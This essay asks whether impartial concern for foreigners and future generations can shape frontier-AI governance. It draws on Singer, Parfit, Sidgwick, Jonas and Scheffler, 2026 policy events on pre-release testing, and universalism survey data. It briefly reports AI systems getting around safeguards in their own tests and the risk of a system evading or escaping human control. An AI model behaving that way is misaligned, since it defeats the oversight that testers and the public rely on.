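# Whether universal moral concern for distant and future people can guide AI governance

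## What universal moral concern means and how it could guide AI governance

Universal moral concern means giving a person's interests no less weight because that person lives in another country, belongs to another group or will be born in another century. Wider versions extend the same concern to other species. The philosopher Peter Singer gave the idea its best-known modern form in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He argued that people had already widened their altruism from family and tribe to nation and race, and that they could not justify stopping until it included every being whose welfare their actions can affect.

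AI governance is the set of laws, standards, treaties and company rules that decide how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the debate is about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build them, and people who have no say live with the results. Those who want strict rules for frontier models often appeal to humanity as a whole. In September 2026 the heads of the companies did so too. *Tech leaders to UN* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that they asked the United Nations to regulate the technology, and that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity. Whether such appeals can shape a rule depends on whose interests the moral concern behind them covers, and on who has to feel that concern for it to have any effect.

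### Four directions of concern

A person's moral circle is the set of beings whose interests that person treats as mattering for their own sake. *Moral circles*, by the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that concern can extend far in one direction and hardly at all in another, rather than widening evenly from family to compatriots, foreigners and animals, as the phrase suggests. Four directions matter for AI: towards strangers now living, future people, animals, and AI systems, if some of them are or become sentient (able to feel pleasure or pain). The usual drawings of the moral circle do not show time.

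A campaigner might spend her weekends protesting outside slaughterhouses but never think about people living in the year 2400. Her neighbour, an engineer, might design a nuclear waste store to stay sealed for ten thousand years and worry about the people who could one day dig it up, but eat bacon every morning. Their moral circles extend in different directions, so it makes little sense to ask whose is larger. They would also want different things from AI policy. The campaigner might ask what automated farming does to pigs, while the engineer might ask what happens to humanity if a powerful system escapes control. A politician who won the support of one could not count on the support of the other. Convergence Analysis expects people whose concern is wide in one direction to have somewhat wider concern in the others, but leaves the strength of that link to be measured.

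Concern also comes in degrees. *Toward a Psychology of Moral Expansiveness* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018) describes a questionnaire on which people sort relatives, foreigners, animals, plants and others into four zones. They feel obliged to secure the welfare of beings in the innermost zone, and think moral concern makes no sense for those in the outermost. Respondents usually place family and friends closest to the centre, followed by members of their own group, outsiders, and then the more sentient animals. The typical respondent therefore has a fairly wide circle of concern but is partial within it, meaning they give extra weight to their family, friends, group or country. Universal moral concern requires distant beings to be inside the circle and to count as much as near ones.

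Some reasons for giving a being less weight are compatible with that condition. A person may care less about an ant than about a cow because she thinks an ant can suffer less. She may also doubt whether a being has moral status, meaning that it matters morally for its own sake. Convergence Analysis gives the example of someone who is certain that human welfare matters but sees only a 25% chance that the welfare of digital minds does. Neither judgement depends on distance. She would break the condition if she accepted that people in 2400 will suffer exactly as people do now but gave their suffering less weight because it comes later.

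The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on impartiality defines an impartial choice as one in which a particular property of the individuals has no influence. Calling a choice impartial therefore tells us little unless the property is named. For universal moral concern, the property is distance in space or time, and other considerations may still count. For example, someone who has promised an heirloom to a friend should not toss a coin to decide who gets it, even though a coin toss is impartial. Much of the dispute over how impartial a government should be is about whether it has an obligation to its own citizens like that created by a promise.

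### Motive, standard and mandate

Universal moral concern could enter AI governance as a motive, as a standard or as a mandate.

Universal moral concern is a motive when people support rules because they care about those the rules protect. For example, a voter might accept slower growth for the sake of people in Lagos or in the next century. Crimston and colleagues found some evidence that broad concern can motivate people in this way. People with more expansive moral circles were more willing to put humanitarian and environmental concerns ahead of personal and national self-interest, and to donate money or even a kidney. But most of this evidence is willingness reported on questionnaires, which is a weaker test than how people respond to an election or a tax bill.

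Universal moral concern acts as a standard when officials weigh policies as if everyone counted, whatever they privately feel. The political philosopher Goodin (1995), in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, defends something close to this. Utilitarianism holds that the right act or policy is the one that produces the most welfare, counting everyone's equally. It has a reputation for being cold and calculating, but Goodin argues that what makes it a poor guide to private life may make it a good one for public officials. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, develop this idea, noting that people rightly favour their own children but expect a legislator to set aside family and friends when she drafts a law. They add that a duty to help everyone, everywhere and always, could take over an individual's whole life, whereas there is less reason to worry about asking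 too much of an institution.

Universal moral concern is a mandate when the law requires an institution to serve all of humanity and a court or parliament can hold it to account if it does not. Future people are obvious candidates for this protection because, as Barrett and Schmidt point out, they cannot vote, lobby or buy anything. Some jurisdictions already have ombudspeople for the future. Their mandate is weak because they typically advise rather than decide, but they are at least responsible for representing future people's interests.

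These roles need different numbers of believers at different times, so one can succeed where another fails. A standard needs only a few. If a handful of economists in a finance ministry rewrite the manual for appraising new rules so that deaths abroad count like deaths at home, every later appraisal changes, even if the public never hears of it. But an appraisal is only advice, and a minister who wants to be re-elected can ignore it. A mandate needs a majority when parliament votes. After that it can bind officials who do not share the concern, although it will probably have little effect if nobody cares enough to enforce it. A motive needs a great many people for as long as the rule lasts. It can get a policy adopted despite a reluctant minister, but the public can care a lot about distant people without knowing which rule would help them, and so back a useless one.

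The case for relying on a standard is weaker than it looks. Officials have careers to protect and voters to please, and they may not take a longer or wider view than anyone else. *Public Service Utilitarianism as a Role Responsibility* (Goodin, 1998) also extends the duty to citizens and voters when they act in those capacities. If Goodin is right, the number of believers needed rises again. Barrett and Schmidt also concede that the difficulties they remove for individuals may return for those who design the institutions, and that loyalty to one's nation might count against giving the far future so much weight.

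Governments can also adopt strict AI rules without universal moral concern. *Three Challenges for a Global AI Ethics* (2025), by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, gives two arguments for worldwide rules. The moral argument appeals to the harm that AI will otherwise do across the world. The other draws on Thomas Hobbes, who held that people accept a common authority because life without one is worse for each of them. Similarly, states accept common rules in order to survive and have peace. Coeckelbergh thinks nationalism makes the moral argument hard to win at present and suggests using both. A government that restrains AI may simply be afraid for its own people, so the restraint alone is not evidence that it acted out of concern for anyone else.

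### What AI governance has to decide

Amodei argues, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that the dangers of AI depend on how companies build it and how societies govern it. If so, the rules matter, and the most immediate ones would settle whether a developer must let outsiders test a model before releasing it, what the testers should look for (help with building biological weapons, say, or a tendency to evade human control), and who can stop a release if they find it. A harder decision is whether to limit development itself. Limits could include a cap on how fast companies make their models more capable, a requirement that people stay in charge of research that AI systems increasingly carry out, or a worldwide halt. More than 60 organisations and experts demanded a worldwide halt in an appeal that the Business and Human Rights Centre published.

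Marwala observes in *The Future of AI Is Everyone's Responsibility* that a handful of companies and governments hold most of the influence over the most powerful AI systems, while people everywhere feel the consequences. Those consequences cross borders easily because anyone can download a model once its developer has published its weights (the numbers that make it work), and an AI system that breaks into computers does not need to be in the same country as its victims.

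Some of the harms could also last long enough to affect future people. Barrett and Schmidt describe how a dictatorship might use AI surveillance to hold on to power for a very long time, and how a sufficiently powerful AI system might fix in place whatever goals its makers first gave it. People born two centuries later would live under either arrangement without having had a chance to object. The extreme case is an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A global catastrophe, an event that kills a large share of humanity, need not be existential, but the survivors' descendants would still inherit a damaged world.

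### The position in late 2026

By December 2026 many governments wanted compulsory testing, but several of those with the most influence over AI had not joined them. In September leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory tests before release, assessment by qualified outsiders and possibly a new international body. Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the Finnish president's website, refers to AI systems that had recently got around the safeguards in their own tests. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not join the call, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

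The US government reviews frontier models before release under a framework it calls voluntary. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, reported doubts in July about whether it was voluntary. By December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, were describing the administration's approach as licensing in effect. They counted three serious proposals in Congress, each of which would let the government block dangerous models. The strongest would also let a federal agency limit how fast capabilities grow, although most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months. California passed a transparency law for frontier developers in 2025.

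Companies have also acted on their own. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off training its next model until at least January 2027 for safety and security reasons. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomes the concern about a commercial race but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially because Anthropic is currently winning that race.

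### The testing rule

Suppose a prosperous country's parliament is considering a rule that no developer may release a new frontier model there until independent testers have spent some months looking for dangerous faults. The country's firms would use older models in the meantime, leaving its citizens somewhat poorer than they would otherwise be. Occasionally the testers would find a fault, the developer would fix it in every copy of the model, and the chance of a global catastrophe would fall slightly. The country's present citizens would bear the whole cost, but the lower risk would benefit everyone else on Earth as much as it benefits them, along with people not yet born.

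A parliament that considered only its own citizens might or might not pass the rule, depending on its cost and the size of the risk. Universal moral concern matters most if the rule is too expensive when only citizens count but worthwhile once foreigners and future people count too. As a motive, it would have to lead voters to pay for the safety of people they will never meet. As a standard, it would change the appraisal the minister receives. As a mandate, it would give some public body a legal duty to speak, or even act, for those who have no vote in the country.

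In the first week of December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for independent researchers to examine advanced AI models before release. She contrasted the £80 million a year that Britain's AI Security Institute receives with worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion. The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law to require such testing. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he reasoned that the developers are in the United States and China, so a British law could do little to restrain them, and Britain might lose access to their models. The government prefers to seek an international agreement.

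Reynolds questions the imagined case's assumption that developers would submit to the test instead of avoiding the country. Other governments can also obstruct testing. The US administration for a time asked American companies not to show new models to Britain's testers before release, and reversed that request only in October, according to a Telegraph story cited by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

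The imagined case also simplifies by assuming that the rule costs only money and that only the country's own citizens pay. Delaying useful technology can also lead to deaths, both at home and abroad. Amodei, who wants AI development to slow down, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. If testing delayed medical research, some of the people who died waiting for a cure would be strangers in other countries, and a voter who cared about everyone equally would have to count their deaths against the rule.

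## Deciding whose interests count and how much

How worthwhile the testing rule seems depends on how much weight foreigners and future people get. Almost every philosopher who has written on the matter gives them some weight. They disagree about whether these people count as much as the citizens who would bear the rule's burdens, and about why anyone should care about people who do not exist yet.

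### Distance in space and time

Peter Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) while at least nine million refugees from East Bengal were short of food and shelter. His first premise is that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. His second is that people who can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so. Utilitarianism.net's *Study Guide* to the essay adds two factual premises, that donations can prevent such deaths and that donors give up little of importance. It follows that spending money on fashionable clothes instead of famine relief is wrong, not merely ungenerous.

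Singer illustrates the principle with a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond and ought to wade in, even though he will muddy his clothes. The principle contains no exception for distance or for the presence of other people who could help. Singer also imagines a donor who gives only £5 because that would be enough if everyone gave it. Not everyone will, so the donor should give more. The same reasoning applies to a government that will pay only its proportional share of the cost of making AI safe while other governments pay nothing.

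In *Outsiders*, Singer (2004) wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had disputed his claim that distance in itself makes no moral difference. How much people should sacrifice is more contested. The pond example supports a weak version of the principle, under which people should prevent very bad things when they can do so without giving up anything morally significant. Under the strong version, they should keep giving until another gift would hurt them as much as it would help the recipient. A parliament could reject the strong version but accept the weak one, and so pay for testing if it cost almost nothing.

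In *The Expanding Circle*, Singer makes a different argument, based on what people commit themselves to when they give reasons. Someone who wants his tribe to accept his conduct cannot just say that it benefits him. He has to offer a reason the others can share, and in doing so he treats his own interests as one set among many. He then has no better ground for putting his tribe's interests above those of other tribes than he had for putting his own first. Singer compares this kind of reasoning to an escalator that carries people further than they meant to go. In her chapter of Cargill and John's *The Long View* (2021), Natalie Cargill doubts that moral concern has widened so smoothly, and she credits much of the widening to a few stubborn campaigners.

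The logic also has a gap, because a reason that everyone can share can still be partial, such as "Parents should put their own children first." In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1907) distinguishes universal principles from equal concern. He holds that whatever is right for one person is right for anyone similar in similar circumstances. This rules out special pleading but allows the rule about parents. To reach equal concern, he adds that the universal good is made up of the goods of all individuals, much as the good of a life is made up of the good of its parts. He argues that no individual's good matters more than another's from "the point of view of the Universe", unless more good is likely to be achieved in one case than in the other. He also holds that a rational being must aim at the good in general.

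Sidgwick thought this principle as self-evident as an axiom of arithmetic. But denying it is not self-contradictory, so a defender of partiality can reject it without being irrational. Sidgwick also thought that, even for the sake of the universal good, people should mostly look after those closest to them, and that they might do more good if they often acted from motives other than universal philanthropy. His principle is a standard for judging conduct, and he did not expect it to be everyone's motive.

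The same standard applies across time. Sidgwick held that when someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness, although effects on later people are less certain. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. It seems to be no excuse that the child did not exist when the glass was left there. Parfit rejects the view, held by some philosophers, that morality covers only people who can help or harm each other, which would exclude the child. In *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* (1981), he argues that timing only seems to matter because it roughly tracks other things, such as how reliable a prediction is.

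The example of leaving glass in a wood supports a duty not to harm people, while the example of walking past a child drowning in a pond supports a duty to help them. A person can agree that the duty not to harm applies however far in the future the harm occurs and still deny that she must make sacrifices to improve the lives of people in 2400.

### Dignity and technological power

Universal concern can rest on the dignity of persons rather than on adding up happiness. Immanuel Kant argued in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that persons, unlike things, have a dignity that makes them irreplaceable, so no one may treat a person merely as a means. This rule covers every rational being, wherever and whenever they live. Kant's duty to help others is looser. It leaves people some choice about whom to help and how much, so they do not have to help a stranger as much as a friend.

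Catholic teaching reaches a similar conclusion from the belief that God made every human being in his image. *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a formal letter on doctrine, applies the idea of human dignity to AI and is about safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum* on the conditions of industrial workers. This teaching lets a Catholic legislator who thinks utilitarianism is monstrous vote for the testing rule out of concern for people she will never meet.

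In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that earlier moralists could concentrate on neighbours and contemporaries because human action had little effect beyond them. Modern technology can alter the conditions of life across the planet and for many generations, and Jonas thought responsibility grows with power. His model is a parent's duty to a newborn baby, who can offer nothing in return but whose helplessness is enough to create the duty. He concluded that people must act so that genuinely human life on Earth can continue. A future in which machines kept people alive like livestock would not qualify as genuinely human.

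Jonas also argued that when humanity's existence is at stake, people should give more weight to bad forecasts than to good ones, because nobody has the right to gamble with everyone's lives. This rule works best when doing nothing is safe. It helps less if a powerful AI system might cause a pandemic but might also be needed to stop one, because acting and not acting could then both lead to disaster. Jonas doubted that democracies could impose the necessary sacrifices, and he considered the advantages of autocracy. That position is awkward for AI policy, where permanent dictatorship is one of the outcomes people want to avoid.

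### What people owe their own

Robert Adams (1989), reviewing *Reasons and Persons*, quotes Parfit's claim that people's reasons for acting should become more impersonal. Bernard Williams thought this would damage something valuable. In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), he discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man has to work out that morality permits husbands to save their wives before he can act, Williams says, he has "one thought too many". An impartial theory may well approve of the rescue, but it would do so because of the rescue's good effects in general, which are not why the man saved his wife. Williams added that attachments and projects give people a reason to go on living at all, and he thought it unreasonable to expect someone to give those up for the general good.

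Williams (2009), in *The point of view of the universe*, raised this objection against Sidgwick. An impartial theorist has to separate what justifies an act from the dispositions that make people who they are. The result can be an esoteric morality, in which a few people know the real justification and the rest live by something else. This is uncomfortable for anyone who wants officials to apply universal concern as a standard. A finance ministry that rewrites its appraisal manual without telling voters has adopted an esoteric morality. Publishing the manual would solve that problem, but voters might then reject the policy.

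Samuel Scheffler defended special obligations in the essays in *Boundaries and Allegiances* (2001). He argued that valuing a friendship for its own sake partly means seeing the friend's needs as reasons to act that other people's needs don't give you. Someone who recognised no such reasons would not really have friends. But he took seriously the objection that when members of a rich group owe each other more, outsiders lose twice, because they miss the benefits of membership and their own claims then count for relatively less. This objection has some force against people in the countries that build frontier models putting their compatriots first.

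These arguments give little support to harming strangers. The husband may swim to his wife first, but he may not push the other person off a raft to make room for her. Parfit grants that, on ordinary moral views, people should give priority to their children, constituents and fellow citizens, but he thinks those relations make no difference when an act may inflict severe harm. Scheffler's special obligations likewise add to what people owe everyone rather than cancel it. Williams's view protects strangers less securely, because he did not think morality would always override the projects that give a person's life its point.

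Utilitarianism does not reliably protect strangers either. If endangering a few strangers did enough good for others, Sidgwick's principle would make it right. Singer avoids this in his 1972 essay by counting "doing something that is wrong in itself" as one of the sacrifices his principle does not require. Kant gives strangers the firmest protection because he holds that their dignity cannot be traded for other benefits.

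A rule against harm therefore has wider support than a rule of equal concern, but it needs interpreting before it can settle an AI policy. Every driver imposes some risk on pedestrians, and few people think driving is wrong for that reason alone, so applying the rule requires deciding how large a chance of severe harm is too large. It also requires distinguishing between a company that releases a dangerous model and a government that fails to stop the release.

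Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, argues that partiality between generations can justify caring more about people who are nearer in time. In a talk on the same argument, he said that moral philosophers had paid it little attention, and that the only sustained criticism he knew of was about a page by Parfit. Parfit objects that kinship fades and then levels off. People might put their children before their grandchildren, but it is hard to see why the fifth generation should matter more to them than the sixth. If Parfit is right, partiality may favour the living over people in 2400, but it gives almost no reason to favour people in 2400 over people in 2500.

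### Caring about the future out of attachment

In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler makes a separate argument that philosophers have relied too heavily on an impartial duty to do good, and that people have reasons to care about future generations that come from what they already value. He had earlier asked readers to imagine that they will live out their natural lives, but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. In another version, everyone becomes infertile, so nobody dies early but no more children are born. Scheffler expects that many people would lose interest in much of what they now do. There would be less point in looking for a cancer treatment that might take fifty years to find, and perhaps in writing a novel or restoring a church.

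If so, the value of people's lives now depends on others living after them. Scheffler thinks this gives people several reasons to care about future generations. They have an interest in leading worthwhile lives, they love humanity and want it to survive, and they want the things they value to last. He also sees a kind of reciprocity, since future people depend on the living for their existence and the living depend on them for meaning. By the early 1980s, Douglas MacLean had similarly argued that concern for posterity is in the interests of people alive now, as quoted in the newsletter that carried Parfit's attack on discounting.

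Attachment to humanity's future could motivate voters more reliably than impartial duty, because it does not ask them to set their personal attachments aside. But it covers less. A future in which a small elite preserved humanity's culture while everyone else lived badly might satisfy much of what Scheffler describes. Protecting people in that future from suffering caused by today's decisions would also require the ordinary duty not to harm. A voter who feels no attachment to humanity's future might have no reason of this kind to consider it.

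### When a policy changes who is born

The duty not to harm is hard to apply to people in the distant future. In Parfit's example, a 14-year-old girl decides to have a child now and, because she is so young, gives it a bad start in life. If she waited, she could give a child a better start, but it would be a different child. The child she has now will have a life worth living, so her decision is not worse for that child, although most people think she should wait. Parfit calls this the non-identity problem.

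An AI policy could raise the same problem on a much larger scale. Suppose a government must choose between fast and slow automation. The fast policy makes people richer for a century, but it leaves AI systems in charge of most public decisions, and later generations cannot take the power back. Under this policy, people in 2350 have lives worth living, though noticeably worse ones than people would have had under the slow policy.

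The choice also affects who those people are. Fast automation closes some workplaces and opens others, so people move to different cities, meet different partners and have children at different times. A couple who conceived more than a month earlier or later would have a different child. Parfit thinks we can plausibly assume that after three centuries, no one alive under one policy would have been born under the other.

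A woman alive in 2350 might complain that the fast policy ruined her prospects, but under the slow policy she would never have existed. Her life is worth living, so the fast policy did not make her worse off, and everyone else alive in 2350 is in the same position. If an act can be wrong only when it makes some particular person worse off, none of them has grounds for complaint.

Parfit suggests comparing how well off people would be under each policy, even if different people would exist. If the same number would live either way, the outcome in which people are worse off is worse. Suppose ten billion people would be alive in 2350 under either policy, and their average welfare would be 80 under the slow policy and 60 under the fast one, where zero is a life barely worth living. The slow policy is then better. But if the fast policy also led to a population of 15 billion, his principle would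 not apply. Total welfare would be higher under the fast policy (900 billion against 800 billion), but average welfare would be lower. Parfit looked for a theory that would handle such cases acceptably and did not find one.

Some philosophers reply that an act can wrong people without making them worse off. The woman in 2350 might have a right to take part in governing herself, and the fast policy might have violated that right even though she would not exist without the policy. A Kantian could object to the policy on that ground. Jonas needs this reply less, because he thought the duty to preserve humanity was not owed to particular future individuals. Scheffler's reasons also still apply, since someone can want humanity to flourish without knowing which people will exist.

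The problem does not affect people who are already alive, who would be the victims of any AI disaster in the next few years. It also does not excuse a company that leaves a hidden fault in a dam's control software, causing the dam to fail in 2130. Parfit accepts that most acts affect who is born, but he says that when nobody can predict the particular effects, we can ignore them and treat the case like the glass in the wood.

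### Extinction and survivable catastrophe

Parfit asks readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. He thinks the difference between the two wars is far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expects most people to think the opposite.

Whose interests count depends partly on whether it is a loss when people who could have existed never do. On a total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare, so extra happy lives make the world better. Sidgwick drew this conclusion when he wrote that a population should grow until its size multiplied by its average happiness is as large as possible. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and nobody suffers from never having existed.

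If eight billion people are alive, a war that kills 99% of them kills 7.92 billion, and a war that kills everyone kills 80 million more. On a person-affecting view, the step from peace to the first war is therefore 99 times as bad as the step from the first war to extinction. A total view also counts the later generations that extinction would prevent. Barrett and Schmidt cite a fairly conservative estimate of a hundred trillion expected future people. If the survivors of the first war could rebuild and have that many descendants, the step to extinction would take away more than 12,000 times as many lives as the first war.

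Which lives count affects how a government should spend a safety budget. Suppose it can afford one of two programmes. The first lowers the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic that would kill 800 million people by one percentage point. The second lowers the chance of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point. If we multiply deaths by the change in probability, the first saves eight million people now alive and the second saves 800,000. Someone with a person-affecting view should choose the first. Someone with a total view should add about ten billion future lives to the second and choose it, assuming humanity would recover from the pandemic. These numbers are invented, and real estimates of extinction risk are far less certain, but better estimates would not remove the disagreement about which lives to count.

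Both views have consequences that many people reject. The total view implies that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than ten billion people with excellent lives, which Parfit calls the Repugnant Conclusion. A strict person-affecting view provides no objection to the fast policy's effects in 2350. Judging by average welfare avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but has other absurd implications. If the French were the best-off people in the world, it implies that it could be better if a disease left everyone else childless and all other nations died out, even if this made the French slightly worse off.

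People can think extinction is uniquely bad without accepting the total view. Parfit points out that people who see little value in a mere sum of happiness may care about science, art and progress towards a just world, and that the greatest achievements in all three may lie ahead. Scheffler's infertility case also supports giving extinction special weight, because it describes a loss in which no one dies early. Sidgwick's reasoning supports survival only if future lives are good on the whole, which he assumed they would be. If an AI-supported tyranny made most lives worse than nothing for thousands of years, someone who holds the total view would have to rank that future below extinction.

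### What this means for AI policy

The rival views agree most about a serious risk to people now alive. If the testing rule removed a one-in-ten-thousand chance of extinction, a country of 60 million would avoid 6,000 expected deaths among its own citizens. A parliament that cared only about those citizens would still have a strong reason to pass the rule, unless it was very expensive. Scheffler, Singer and a Catholic legislator could all support it.

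Singer and defenders of special obligations disagree about how much a country should spend when most of the benefit goes abroad. Singer counts a death prevented in Lagos as much as one prevented at home, while a defender of special obligations may give it less weight. But the duty not to harm puts more of the burden on countries whose companies build the models. A country that only imports frontier models would be helping foreigners by testing them. By doing the same tests, the United States and China would be preventing their own companies from endangering foreigners, which is harder to refuse on grounds of partiality.

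Moral theories would also disagree about a long pause in AI development. On a person-affecting view, only a substantial reduction in risk to people now alive could justify the deaths caused by delaying medical research. On a total view, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction might be enough. The theories would divide differently over permanently handing political control to AI systems. If people remained numerous and contented, a utilitarian who cared only about happiness would have little objection. Jonas would object that such a life was no longer genuinely human, and a Kantian would object that people had lost the power to govern themselves.

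## Measuring how far people's concern reaches among the living

Nearly all voters care more about some people than about others, and researchers have tried to measure by how much. The largest attempt is the Global Universalism Survey, which Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) present in *Universalism*. Universalism here means treating strangers the same as members of one's own groups when dividing a benefit. Between September 2020 and February 2021, Gallup interviewed about 64,000 people in 60 countries that are home to 85% of the world's population.

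### Dividing $1,000

The interviewers asked people to imagine that they had earned $1,000, or a comparable sum in local currency, but had to divide it all between two other people with the same standard of living. One was a random stranger from the respondent's country. The other, depending on the question, was a relative, a friend, a neighbour, someone of the same religion, or someone of the same ethnic background. Each respondent answered two of these five questions, chosen at random, and then divided another $1,000 between a random compatriot and a random person from anywhere in the world.

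Suppose a woman in Brazil gives $800 to a friend and $200 to the stranger. Next she gives $600 to someone who shares her religion and $400 to the stranger. Her domestic score is 30, the average percentage she gave to strangers. She then gives $600 to a Brazilian and $400 to a foreigner, so her foreign score is 40. Her overall score is the average of the two, 35, compared with a sample average of 37. Someone who always split the money equally would score 50, and someone who always gave everything to the closer person would score 0.

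These scores have a precise meaning if we assume that people's welfare rises with the logarithm of their money, so that each extra dollar helps them less than the one before. A respondent who gives her friend's welfare a weight of *a* and the stranger's a weight of *b* will then give the friend *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the money. The Brazilian woman's first answer implies that she gives her friend's welfare four times the weight of a stranger's.

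The score depends only on the ratio of the weights. Boyer Kassem and Duchene, in *How to properly measure moral universalism*, point out that the method measures how evenly people spread a given amount of altruism, not how altruistic they are. A miser who gives everyone else's welfare 1% of the weight he gives his own scores a perfect 50. A generous woman who gives her friends 80% of the weight she gives herself, and strangers 40%, scores only 33. But she cares forty times as much about a stranger as he does, and she is much more likely to vote for a rule that requires a sacrifice from her.

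### Who splits the money equally

About 26% of respondents split the money equally every time, while 17% gave strangers a fifth of it or less. People favoured relatives most and split the money more evenly when the closer person only shared their religion or ethnicity. They favoured an unknown compatriot over a foreigner about as strongly as they favoured members of their own groups over an unknown compatriot.

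Most people who favour their own also seem to think they should. Half the respondents were asked what they thought was morally right, and this reduced the closer person's share by only 0.6 percentage points, from about 63%. Telling some respondents to assume that both recipients were equally good people made no detectable difference. The survey cannot settle whether Singer or Scheffler is right about special obligations, but it suggests that campaigners would be wrong to accuse most voters of failing to live up to their own impartial ideals.

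Average scores range from about 26 in China, India and Israel to 46 in Ethiopia. They tend to be high in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America and low in East Asia, South Asia and Eastern Europe. Country explains only 8.4% of the variation between individuals. Some of the rest is measurement error, but people within each country clearly differ widely.

Cappelen and colleagues found that richer countries are, if anything, slightly less universalist, although some psychologists had expected rich Western countries to be unusually universalist. The correlation between universalism and income per head is −0.24, which could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and it comes entirely from how people treat strangers in their own country. National income is essentially unrelated to how people divide money between compatriots and foreigners.

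Women and younger people are a little more universalist almost everywhere, by about two points each. Graduates and people in big cities score higher in the rich West, but tend to score lower in low- and middle-income countries. This is some evidence against the view that more schooling and bigger cities widen people's concern. It could also mislead a policy adviser in London or San Francisco who mostly knows urban graduates.

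Oddly, the more distant person received the larger share in 11% of the decisions. Among the people who gave these answers, those who had given strangers more were less likely to have helped one recently. The researchers concluded that many of these people, or their interviewers, had mixed up the two recipients, so they reversed the answers of 6.8% of respondents. Almost all the results are similar without this correction, but the evidence on democracy differs.

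### Trust, kinship and democracy

In more universalist countries, people's trust in outsiders is closer to their trust in family, neighbours and acquaintances. The correlation between universalism and this gap in trust is −0.64 after adjusting for income, which is strong for two surveys that asked different people different questions. This matters for AI treaties because voters who distrust foreigners may doubt that other countries will keep their promises.

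Family structure may explain part of the variation. Where people mostly work and trade with their relatives, the economy depends on loyalty to relatives, so parents have good reason to teach it. Universalism is lower in countries whose populations descend from societies with tight extended families. The correlation is −0.42 after adjusting for income, but without the adjustment it is only −0.18 and not statistically significant. Countries with more cousin marriage are also less universalist. However, the survey covers only 60 countries, which differ in many other ways, so these comparisons cannot show that family structure is the cause.

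The researchers tried harder to establish whether democracy makes people more universalist. They compared age groups across countries, because younger people have spent more of their lives under democracy than their elders in some countries and less in others. This helps separate the effect of democracy from the effects of age and nationality. Each extra point in a person's lifetime average on a ten-point democracy scale was associated with a universalism score 0.38 points higher. If the relationship is causal, living one's whole life at the top of the scale instead of the bottom would add about four points to the score.

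They also compared 2,741 migrants who lived in the same countries but came from different ones. Migrants from more democratic countries treated domestic strangers more equally, but did not clearly differ in how they treated foreigners. Cappelen and colleagues call the evidence tentative. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and the estimates are not statistically significant with the uncorrected answers. Any effect of democracy seems to be small and mainly on how people treat fellow citizens, so it would do little to make voters pay for the safety of foreigners.

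### Moral circles and identification with humanity

*Moral Expansiveness* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2016) introduced the questionnaire mentioned earlier, the Moral Expansiveness Scale, on which people sort beings into four zones of concern. It lists 30 entities, from family members to plants, and gives three points for each one in the innermost zone, two for the next, one for the fringes and none for those outside. People can show more concern for one entity without showing less for another, so the scale can distinguish the miser from the generous woman if both answer honestly.

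The total, which runs from 0 to 90, is a poor guide to who receives the concern. One person might fill the innermost zone with every human on the list except villains and exclude all the animals, plants and landscapes from concern. Another might fill it with family, friends and all of nature and exclude every other human. Both would score 45. Only the first would be likely to care about an AI rule that protects foreigners, so predicting support for such a rule requires the scores for separate groups. Among 117 Americans in the first study, family and friends received 8.9 of a possible 9 points, people outside the respondent's own groups received 4.5, and villains received 1.1.

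Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2023), in *Moral expansiveness around the world*, gave the scale to 6,665 people at universities in a project covering 36 countries. The average score was 45.9, and country explained about 4% of the variation. Students who trusted other people more than their compatriots did had slightly wider circles, and those who saw a larger gap between rich and poor had slightly narrower ones. A country's wealth, level of democracy and official inequality measures did not predict its average score. The students' average age was 22, which makes them a poor guide to an electorate, and richer countries were overrepresented. But people differed much more within countries than between them, and this finding is more convincing because the Global Universalism Survey found the same with a far more representative sample.

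A third instrument, the Identification With All Humanity Scale, measures how much people identify with humanity as a whole. McFarland, Webb and Brown (2012) describe it in *All Humanity Is My Ingroup*. People answer nine questions each about their community, their country and "all humans everywhere", rating matters such as love and concern from 1 to 5. The scale draws on the psychologists Alfred Adler and Abraham Maslow, who thought that fully mature people care deeply about everyone.

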